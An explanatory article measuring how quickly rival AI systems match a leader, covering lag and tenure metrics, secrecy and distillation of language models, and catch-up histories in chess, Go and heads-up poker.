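# How quickly rival AI systems catch up with a leading one

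## What it means to lead and to catch up

An artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes becomes clearly the best at something, such as playing a board game, predicting protein shapes or answering questions in ordinary language. Other systems have reached the leader's level within weeks in some cases and never in others. How long a lead usually lasts bears on whether one system or one developer could stay ahead of everyone else for good.

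Writers often use "diffusion" to mean either the adoption of a technology, which is how many people and firms use it, or the spread of the ability to build it. Catching up with a leader depends on the ability to build. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier wrote in 2022, followed OpenAI's GPT-3 of May 2020 and eight similar language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). Cottier estimated that by late 2022 hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run such a model on their own setup. But he was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 only machine learning companies with more than $10 million in capital had publicly built one, alone or with a university or state partner. His own definition of diffusion covers the acquisition of any trained model, code, dataset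 or idea, so it includes downloading a model, which doesn't show that someone could build one.

### Catch-up time, lag and tenure

A *landmark result* is the first public demonstration that an AI system has reached a given level in a domain. A *rival* is a system from a different developer that reaches the level of the landmark result. The *frontier* is the best performance of any publicly known system on a given date.

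People measure a lead in several ways and often mix them up. *Catch-up time* is the time from a landmark result until the first rival matches it, regardless of any progress the leader makes in the meantime. *Lag* is how long ago the best system was at the level a follower has reached on a particular day. *Tenure* is how long a system stays first on a given measure.

An invented example shows how these differ. Developers A and B each keep improving a single system, and both run the same test on their systems every six months. The systems' scores rise steadily between tests.

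| Month | A's score | B's score | Gap in points | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | no system yet | – | – |
| 6 | 44 | 40 | 4 | 6 months |
| 12 | 52 | 44 | 8 | 6 months |
| 18 | 64 | 52 | 12 | 6 months |
| 24 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 6 months |

B is six months behind on every date, but the gap in points quadruples because A improves faster each half-year and B only repeats A's path. Suppose that A's score of 52 in month 12 was the landmark result. B matches it in month 18, so the catch-up time is six months. By then A has 64, so its lead in points has grown even though B has matched the landmark score. A's tenure is 24 months so far.

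Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of how an older level of performance can spread while the leader stays ahead. The model is based on *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a system. If a developer spends *i* dollars, performance is *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)), where *H* converts dollars into operations and reflects the price of hardware, and *A* converts operations into performance and reflects the quality of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. As a result, any given performance costs less than it used to, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a system to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys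 more performance than it used to, which is the performance effect. A big spender therefore gets a new ability first, a medium-sized company gets it later and an individual later still, by which time the big spender has reached a higher level.

That version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues then drop both assumptions, because large developers have raised their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods than they once did. Either change widens the gap. A ceiling on test scores narrows it. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leader almost no room to improve. Followers catch up on such a test whatever happens on other tasks, so a shrinking gap in points may only mean that the test no longer has enough hard questions to separate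 the systems.

AI models are usually compared on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the ECI to measure tenure, the number of days from the release of a model that beats every earlier one to the release of the next such model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. The 17 models that have led since then, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. A short tenure doesn't by itself show that competitors are close, because a company can overtake its own model. One of the 17, OpenAI's o1-mini, led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1. Epoch also counts any rise in the estimated top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and a stricter rule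 would lengthen some tenures.

Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best model that anyone could download that day and finding the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark results and treats the follower as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. The average for January to May 2026 was four months, or eight points. If Epoch had required the follower's best estimate to be strictly higher, the same data would have given six months. The measured lag therefore depends considerably on how "the same level" is defined, and also on the choice of test. On computer security alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

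Epoch measures lag from the last day the frontier stood at a given level, while catch-up time starts on the first. The two results are very different when the frontier stays at one level for a long time. A model that matched GPT-4 on the last of its 352 days in the lead would have had a catch-up time of almost a year and a lag of zero.

### One delay, two dates

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reached several of the same benchmark levels. The delay was 130 days, or about 4.3 months. Anyone plotting many such delays to see whether rivals are catching up faster has to choose whether to date this one to September 2024 or January 2025.

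The forward-looking reading assigns the delay to September 2024, when the leader was released. It measures how long others take to match the system in front, which is what most people want to know. The backward-looking reading assigns the delay to January 2025, when the rival arrived, and measures the age of the level that the followers have just reached.

The forward-looking reading underestimates the average gap when it leaves out gaps that are still open. Imagine four landmark results in the same January, which rivals match after 2, 4, 10 and 20 months, for a true average of 9 months. An analyst who calculates the average in July sees only the first two matches and gets 3 months. By the following January, three gaps have closed and the average is 5.3 months. This bias is largest for the most recent landmark results, so a forward-looking chart will tend to slope downwards towards the present,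 as if rivals were speeding up, even when their pace hasn't changed.

One way to handle gaps that are still open is to count them as minimums ("at least six months so far"), as medical statisticians do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The other is to measure only completed delays, looking back from the date a rival caught up to the date of the leader's result. But a backward-looking lag of four months does not mean that someone will match today's leader four months from now. These figures also omit landmark results that no rival ever matches, so they are a poor guide to fields where the leader stayed alone.

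### Ways of reaching the same level

Some rivals copy more than others. Training sets a model's *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the model does with an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 2 from July 2023, is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot take them back afterwards. A *closed model*, such as GPT-4, is available only through its developer's service, and the developer can charge for it, restrict it or switch it off.

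*Replication* is a deliberate attempt to rebuild a known system from what its makers have published about it. Cottier defines it narrowly, requiring the copy to have an identical architecture, be trained from scratch and score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. He admits that the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Incremental research* produces a similar or better system by making a relatively small change to existing methods, without copying a particular system. Two teams can also arrive at the same idea independently, though they have usually read much of the same earlier work.

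*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies distill their own expensive models to get cheaper versions, and they can also distill a competitor's. Buck notes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that open-weight models probably owe a substantial amount to distillation. If so, the gap in scores understates how far behind their developers' own methods are. Such a model is still a rival by the definition above, since it reaches the level, but it got there partly by training on the leader's outputs.

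The kind of system catching up also matters. A *specialised system*, such as a chess engine, serves one domain. A *general model*, now usually a large language model, works across many domains and can match a specialised system without anyone having set out to copy it.

### Public dates and hidden systems

All these measures use public dates, but developers generally have a system before they show it. Buck puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, about seven months before its release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), people inside OpenAI could use GPT-4 six months before the public could. Buck counts ten months of secrecy for o1, from November 2023, when the work was known as Q*, to September 2024. The *internal frontier* is the best performance of any system that exists, including those that developers have not disclosed,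 so it is always at least as high as the public frontier.

If the leader keeps its finished system private for *a* months and the rival does so for *b* months, the delay between the public dates is the real delay plus *b* minus *a*. There is no error if both wait equally long, but a rival that waits longer than the leader looks slower than it was. Cottier found that the AI company DeepMind dated its language model Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, to December 2020 but published it only in December 2021. Counting from GPT-3's publication, DeepMind caught up in seven months by the first date and nineteen by the second.

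The o1 case points in the opposite direction. If the system of November 2023 was already as good as o1-preview, which outsiders do not know, then DeepSeek needed about fourteen months instead of 4.3, minus however long it held R1 before releasing it. The public date is still the right starting point for measuring how long rivals took once everybody could see that such a system was possible, but it is a much worse guide to who was actually ahead.

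Buck thinks that competition has shortened these waits. Overall, he guesses that inside information from an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, though he expects secrecy to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to feel no pressure to release. Developers can also disclose a model without releasing it. Anthropic had no plans to release its Mythos model when it published the model's test results, a month after it began using the model internally. Those results put Mythos on the public frontier, but the public has to take the developer's word for them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "unreleased models" for those that only, or almost only, the developer can use, and warns that the abilities of the most advanced ones may be especially hard to assess.

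In November 2026 the gap between released and unreleased models became news. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, relays the employees' claim that the companies' next models beat every released system at mathematics, science and AI research, and that some may never reach the public. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week earlier. The employees' accounts include no scores, so nobody can convert them into a lag in months. At least one result is public, however. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since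 1859. According to Exame, the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, hold it back partly because competitors might distil it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. A rival that matched the models on sale could then still be well behind the large one.

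## Chess and Go

Anyone with copies of two chess or Go programs can play them against each other, which makes it easier than in most domains to tell when a rival has caught up. But the landmark systems were never available for such matches. IBM retired Deep Blue after it beat the world chess champion in 1997. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, which beat one of the best Go players in 2016, or AlphaZero, which beat a champion chess program in 2017. Rivals had to beat people or other programs to show that they had reached the same level.

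Chess and Go players measure strength on the Elo scale, where only the difference between ratings matters. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu's chess computer began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and later moved to IBM, which renamed it Deep Blue. The 1997 version was a supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Like most chess programs of the time, it used *alpha-beta search*, which looks ahead through moves and replies and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. For example, once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it skips the other replies to that move.

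Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. The rematch in New York in May 1997 was tied 2½–2½ before the last game, which Kasparov lost on 11 May in 19 moves. Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion under tournament rules. IBM turned down a further match.

Most of the later challengers were software on computers that anyone could buy.

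| Match | Program's hardware | Program's score | Time since Deep Blue's win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz v Vladimir Kramnik, October 2002 | commercial computer | 4–4 | 5 years 5 months |
| Deep Junior v Kasparov, early 2003 | commercial computer | 3–3 | 5 years 9 months |
| X3D Fritz v Kasparov, November 2003 | four Intel Xeon processors | 2–2 | 6 years 6 months |
| Hydra v Michael Adams, June 2005 | special chess hardware | 5½–½ | 8 years 1 month |
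| Deep Fritz v Kramnik, late 2006 | desktop computer | 4–2 | 9 years 7 months |

Kramnik was world champion in both 2002 and 2006, so Deep Fritz's second match is the first in the table after Deep Blue's in which a program beat a reigning world champion. That gives a catch-up time of about nine and a half years. But a program could have been as strong as Deep Blue without winning such a match, and it is much harder to say when a program first reached that strength.

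Six games are very little evidence of Deep Blue's strength. Its two wins, three draws and one loss correspond to a rating about 60 points above Kasparov's, but a rough 95% margin runs from 140 points below his to 310 points above. The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 are well within that range, so Deep Fritz may already have been Deep Blue's equal in Bahrain in 2002, or earlier.

Grandmasters had also had five more years to practise against computers by 2002, so the same program might have done better in 1997. Kramnik won two of his games in 2002 by playing quietly for advantages too distant for the program's search to find. The 2006 result was partly luck, because Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move.

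Hydra was a convincing rival to Deep Blue by 2005. It easily beat Adams, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, and Ulf Lorenz, one of Hydra's designers, put its rating above 3000, which no human has ever reached. But Hydra used special hardware, as Deep Blue had, so it doesn't show that ordinary computers had caught up.

This evidence suggests that rivals took between about five and a half and nine and a half years to catch up with Deep Blue. A direct match could have settled the question, but Deep Blue was not available to play after 1997.

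### How AlphaGo worked

Alpha-beta search needs a quick way to score the positions where it stops looking ahead. Chess programmers wrote scoring formulas by hand, with points for pieces, king safety and so on. Nobody managed to write a good formula for Go. A Go position allows about 250 moves, and a stone's value can depend on the whole board. There are about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

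Go programmers turned to *Monte Carlo tree search* instead. In its basic form, it evaluates a position by playing many random games to the end and counting the wins. Programs that used it played as well as strong amateurs. By 2011 Zen, a Japanese program, had reached amateur 5 dan, a rank above most hobbyists. But as late as September 2015, no program was publicly known to have beaten a professional without a handicap.

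DeepMind kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from expert games to predict strong players' moves, then improved it through games against itself. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. The search uses the policy network to choose which moves to focus on and the value network to judge positions without playing every line to the end.

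The search then has to divide its time between moves that look good already and moves that it has hardly examined. AlphaGo and its successors do this with variants of one formula. In the version that a later program, KataGo, uses, the search repeatedly picks the move *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + 1.1 × *P*(*c*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*c*))

*V*(*c*) is the average result so far of the positions that follow the move, *P*(*c*) is the policy network's probability for it, *N*(*c*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries across all moves.

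Suppose the search has made 100 tries. It has tried move A 60 times, with an average value of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.5. It has tried move B only 9 times, with an average value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2. The formula gives A about 0.64 and B 0.72, so the search tries B next even though A has the better average. If ten more tries leave B's average at 0.50, B falls to about 0.62 and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

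AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. The match with Lee is the landmark result, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date when a program became better than every human. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. By October, DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that the October version would beat Ke Jie in most games if the May version could have beaten him in more than 11% of games.

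### What the AlphaGo Zero paper gave followers

The October 2017 version was AlphaGo Zero. It learned without any human games, and a single network did the work of both the policy network and the value network. DeepMind's paper described the training as a loop:

1. The network plays games against itself and uses tree search to choose the moves.
2. The program stores each position, the share of its tries that the search gave to each move, and the winner of the game.
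3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those shares and its forecast comes closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network makes the next searches better, and those searches produce better examples to learn from.

For each position, training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖². The first term is larger when the network's forecast of the game's result, *v*, is further from the actual result, *z*. The second is larger when the network's own probabilities, **p**, are further from the shares from the search, **π**. The last term discourages very large weights.

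AlphaGo Zero was much easier to copy than the original AlphaGo. Rivals needed no library of expert games and had only one network to train. Besides the rules of Go, they mainly needed a huge amount of computing power.

DeepMind released neither its code nor its weights, and its paper omitted some details. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe how they rebuilt the system at Facebook. DeepMind had not stated the constant that controls how much the search explores for AlphaGo Zero or its successor, AlphaZero, so the Facebook team settled on 1.5 (KataGo's formula uses 1.1). DeepMind had also described one setting for the self-play games without making clear whether it applied to training too. Nor had it disclosed how many machines generated AlphaGo Zero's games, so outsiders could not work out the total cost.

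### Donated computers and Facebook's GPUs

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, about a week after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out. He had the method but far less computing power than DeepMind, so he asked volunteers to run the self-play games on their own computers.

This kind of training suits volunteers because nearly all the computing goes into playing games, and one game doesn't depend on another. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games for AlphaZero and only 64 to train its networks. Facebook used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for games and 8 for training. A volunteer's computer can download the latest network, play a few games and send back the records, while a small central machine does the training.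 Language models are much harder to train this way because the processors must constantly exchange large amounts of data.

Donated computing was slow, however, and Leela Zero needed well over a year for a training run comparable to one Facebook completed in about two weeks. Bugs also slowed its learning during the first 10–15% of the run. Facebook's ELF OpenGo prototype overtook Leela Zero in the spring of 2018, beating its 25 April network by 980 games to 18, a difference of about 700 Elo points.

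The same prototype won all 20 games it played against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Kim Ji-seok and Shin Jin-seo, who ranked third and fifth. The humans had unlimited time, while the program ran on a single GPU and took less than 50 seconds a move. Tian and colleagues note that it still had weaknesses, for example in "ladders", long chases across the board that human beginners learn to read. But none of the professionals kept the advantages that these mistakes gave them.

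ELF OpenGo thus matched AlphaGo's landmark result after 25 months, and six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The catch-up time for Go is probably shorter, because companies already had private programs before then. Tencent's Fine Art won the UEC Cup, a tournament for Go programs in Tokyo, in March 2017, ahead of a new version of Zen that also used neural networks. A week later it beat the Japanese professional Ryo Ichiriki. If these wins count as reaching AlphaGo's level, the catch-up time was 12 months. But a single game against Ichiriki is much weaker evidence than a five-game match against Lee, and outsiders could not download Fine Art and test it.

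Facebook published its code and trained network on 2 May 2018, which immediately gave everyone a superhuman Go program, though not the ability to build one. Even Facebook couldn't retrain the prototype, because its engineers had changed the code halfway through training. For their paper, Tian and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on 2,000 GPUs. It reached superhuman strength after 9 days, and they stopped training after about 16 days and some 20 million games. The final network was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. Facebook AI (2019) admitted that most researchers could not repeat this even with the code, because they lacked the computing power.

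Tencent also released an open program, PhoenixGo, along with a trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists it among the rebuilds of AlphaGo Zero. By early 2019 there were at least five open programs of this kind, and Tian and colleagues rated PhoenixGo and two others about as strong as Leela Zero.

### KataGo's cheaper training

ELF OpenGo showed that a company with 2,000 GPUs could catch up, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) showed that far fewer were enough. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained KataGo on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo's final network had taken about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much. KataGo was also stronger, winning 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both programs searched the same number of positions and doing slightly better when both had the same time.

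Some of the saving came from varying how deeply the program searched before each move. A Go game has hundreds of moves but only one result, so a network needs many games to learn to forecast results, and quick searches let it play more of them. But it needs deep searches to learn good moves, and these make each game take longer. AlphaZero used the same search effort on every move. KataGo searches deeply on a random quarter of its moves, learns move choice only from those, and plays the rest quickly to finish more games. When Wu removed this technique, training took 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

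Another improvement is that KataGo learns to predict who will own each point at the end and what the score will be, as well as who will win. After a loss, comparing the ownership predictions with the final board shows which areas the network misjudged, which the result alone can't show. Training without these extra predictions took 1.65 times as long.

Wu tested six such changes separately, and their effects multiply to about 9.1, less than a fifth of the headline figure of 50. Wu thinks his two-day test runs were too short to show the full effect of several techniques, and that differences in hardware and engineering explain part of the rest. He could not afford to rebuild a system with thousands of chips to find out. The figure of 50 is therefore a fair comparison of what two projects spent, but nobody has shown that better algorithms account for all of it. Two of the six changes, worth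 a factor of about 2.6 together, rely on facts about Go and would not carry over to other problems unchanged.

Wu also estimates that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, though he had to guess how much computation Leela Zero used for some of its training because part of its data was no longer online. Training partly on games from Facebook's networks also helped Leela Zero.

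KataGo's developers used much of the gain in training efficiency to build a stronger program. KataGo's first strong network took 513 GPU-days to train, while later ones took over 15,000, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is about 41 GPU-years, more than half of what Facebook had used. From late 2020, volunteers supplied computing for KataGo, as they had for Leela Zero.

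### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that could learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it played Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008. Stockfish had won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for chess programs, in 2016. It used alpha-beta search and a scoring formula that people had written and tuned by hand.

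Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training on 5,000 TPUs. In a 100-game match, the finished program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its neural network must have been far better at picking out the positions worth examining. In another 1,200 games, which started from twelve popular openings, Stockfish won 24 and lost 290.

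Chess programmers questioned the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, pointed out that both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads, far more than its developers had properly tested, with only one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already analysed. The version was also a year old. The hardware was impossible to equalise because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

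DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in a paper in *Science* in December 2018. For a new match, it gave Stockfish 32 gigabytes of memory and each program three hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The objections had been reasonable, and the first match probably overstated the margin, but AlphaZero was the better player.

### Leela Chess Zero

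On 9 January 2018, about a month after DeepMind's first AlphaZero paper, Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela. Linscott, a Stockfish developer, adapted Pascutto's Leela Zero from Go to chess. Volunteers again supplied the games.

Leela first competed at TCEC in April 2018, in the lowest division, and won only one of its 28 games, because its opponent crashed. By August it had won that division, and by December it had reached the top one. That month the *Science* paper gave details of AlphaZero's design and training that DeepMind had not disclosed before. Leela's developers soon adopted them, which made the program stronger and its training more efficient.

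AlphaZero never played in public either, but later programs can still be tested against its opponent. Anyone can download Stockfish 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero in 2017, whereas no one can now play Kasparov as he was in 1997. By January 2019 Leela could beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, which gives a catch-up time of 13 months. It is less certain whether Leela could match AlphaZero's margin of victory at that point.

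Beating the newest Stockfish is a stricter test, because Stockfish had improved in the meantime. TCEC ends each season with a *superfinal*, a 100-game match between the top two programs. Leela lost its first superfinal to Stockfish by one point in February 2019 and won the next in May, 17 months after AlphaZero's match.

| TCEC season | End of season | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
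| 14 | February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50½–49½ |
| 15 | May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53½–46½ |
| 16 | October 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54½–45½ |
| 17 | April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52½–47½ |
| 18 | July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53½–46½ |
| 19 | October 2020 | Stockfish with NNUE | Leela | 54½–45½ |

AllieStein, the runner-up in season 16, combined two offshoots of Leela. For about a year and a half, Stockfish and programs in the AlphaZero tradition were close to equal, and each won some matches.

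### How Stockfish pulled ahead again

Stockfish's developers could not simply add a network like Leela's. Alpha-beta search depends on scoring tens of millions of positions a second, and a large network would have eliminated nearly all of that speed. The solution was a small type of network that shogi programmers had devised, called an *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE.

NNUE relies on neighbouring positions in a search being almost identical. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square, and an ordinary move changes only a few of them. The program keeps the result of the first and largest layer in memory, subtracts the moved piece's contribution on its old square and adds its contribution on the new one. The remaining layers are small enough for an ordinary processor to calculate very quickly. Stockfish could therefore keep its deep search while a trained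 network replaced most of the hand-written scoring.

The developers added NNUE in August 2020 and released it in Stockfish 12 on 2 September. Stockfish 12 played Stockfish 11 in pairs of games from the same opening, with each program taking White once, and won ten times as many pairs as it lost. In July 2023 the developers deleted the last of the hand-written scoring formula.

Stockfish had already regained the TCEC title in July 2020, without NNUE, so the network didn't cause that win. Before NNUE, Stockfish and Leela had been trading the title, but since then Stockfish has won every season.

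Stockfish retook the lead partly with the help of Leela's own work. Its developers later trained their networks on positions from Leela's self-play games, along with Leela's evaluations of them. In effect they distilled those evaluations into a much smaller network, with the consent of Leela's developers. Stockfish also had its own volunteers, who since 2013 have lent their computers to Fishtest, a system that plays tens of thousands of games to decide whether a proposed change makes Stockfish stronger. By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10 billion games. Leela's new learning method had briefly put it ahead, but Stockfish's many contributors then adopted the part of that method that suited their program's search.

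### The leaders in 2026

Stockfish still leads in chess. It has won twelve TCEC seasons in a row, most recently in April 2026, when it beat a newer program called Reckless 59–41. Leela came third that season, but in November 2026 it lost the final of the TCEC Cup, a shorter knockout event, to Stockfish by only 12½–11½.

The leader in Go is less clear. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* described KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and KataGo has the best-supported claim to lead the open programs. That ranking leaves out closed programs, such as the Chinese programs Fine Art and Golaxy, which outsiders cannot download and test.

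## Poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

Rivals eventually matched every landmark system in chess and Go. Both games had regular tournaments for programs and large groups of volunteers, so someone was always trying to catch up. Fewer developers have worked on poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy, and some of the landmark results in these games have no obvious rival.

In all four games, players must act without knowing everything their opponents know or plan. Poker players hide their cards. StarCraft and Dota players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time.

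### Two poker programs in one winter

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and bet as much as they like over four rounds, while up to five shared cards appear on the table. The game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the larger of which is called the big blind, and researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizable.

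The kind of search that works in chess fails in poker. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will keep to that mix calculates an average value of zero for each move. It might then play rock every time, and the opponent would switch to paper. Similarly, the value of a bluff in poker depends on how often the player bluffs.

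Poker programs therefore aim for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows such a strategy cannot lose on average, provided the players take turns in each position. Programs usually approximate an equilibrium by *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program plays against itself, compares what each action would have earned with the average for its current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. Suppose it folds, calls and raises equally often, and these actions would have earned −1, 2 and 5 chips. The average is 2, so the total for folding falls by 3, calling's stays the same and raising's rises by 3. The program then raises more often. Its average strategy over many hands approaches an equilibrium.

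Two teams used this method to beat professionals within weeks of each other. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague. The program works out a new strategy each time it has to act. It tracks how likely it would be to hold each possible hand, given its play so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. It then looks a limited distance ahead and uses neural networks to estimate what every hand is worth beyond that point. The team trained the networks on millions of randomly generated poker situations.

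DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in November and December 2016 and won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Only 11 of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands the team had asked for. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin, and its average lead over the 11 was 394 mbb per hand after a correction for luck.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, first computed a rough strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). During play, it followed this "blueprint" in the early rounds. From the third round at the latest, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, and it did so again whenever the opponent made a bet that the simplified game had left out. Each new solution had to fit the blueprint, so that the opponent could not profit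 from the switch. A third part of the program filled gaps in the blueprint, starting with bets that the human players had made. As *Learning to Play* points out, Libratus originally did not use the deep learning that DeepStack relied on.

Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in the two-player game from 11 to 30 January 2017, with a $200,000 prize pool. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, which works out at 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) a hand.

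The DeepStack team had posted its results on 6 January, so the catch-up time between the two public results is 24 days. But Libratus's developers did not copy DeepStack. They had submitted a paper on their search method, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, to a workshop in October 2016, before DeepStack played its first hand against a professional. Both teams had worked on poker for years and drew on the same earlier research. The 24 days are therefore the time between the ends of two long projects, and don't measure how long it would take to build such a program after seeing one.

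Outsiders had not expected either result. In 2015 an earlier program, Claudico, had lost to four professionals by about 90 mbb over 80,000 hands. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an interview in which Noam Brown, one of Libratus's two developers, recalls that people took this defeat as a sign that programs were still far from threatening top players.

### Was DeepStack as good as Libratus?

DeepStack's winning margin was over three times as large as Libratus's, but the two programs played different opponents. Brown and colleagues argue that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, and that DeepStack never beat the best earlier programs despite more than a million processor-core hours of training. Two of the three authors built Libratus, so they had a stake in the comparison.

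In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) tested the second point by rebuilding DeepStack. Their copy played 150,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and lost by 63 mbb. The standard error was 40 mbb, so the loss could easily have been due to chance. The copy also differed slightly from the original because DeepStack's developers had not described every detail, though the copy's networks were more accurate on most measures. Brown co-authored this paper too.

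Zarick and colleagues then improved the method and called the result Supremus. Compared with DeepStack, it used more training data, considered more bet sizes and solved positions much faster on graphics processors. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb, with a standard error of 44. Zarick and colleagues did not report a match against people.

In the same month, Facebook presented ReBeL, which learned through self-play and used less poker knowledge than earlier programs. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) reports a match between ReBeL and Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals who played Libratus.

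| Program | Opponent | Hands | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 mbb |
| Libratus, 2017 | four specialists | 120,000 | 147 mbb |
| Supremus, 2020 | Slumbot | 150,000 | 176 mbb |
| ReBeL, 2020 | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 mbb |

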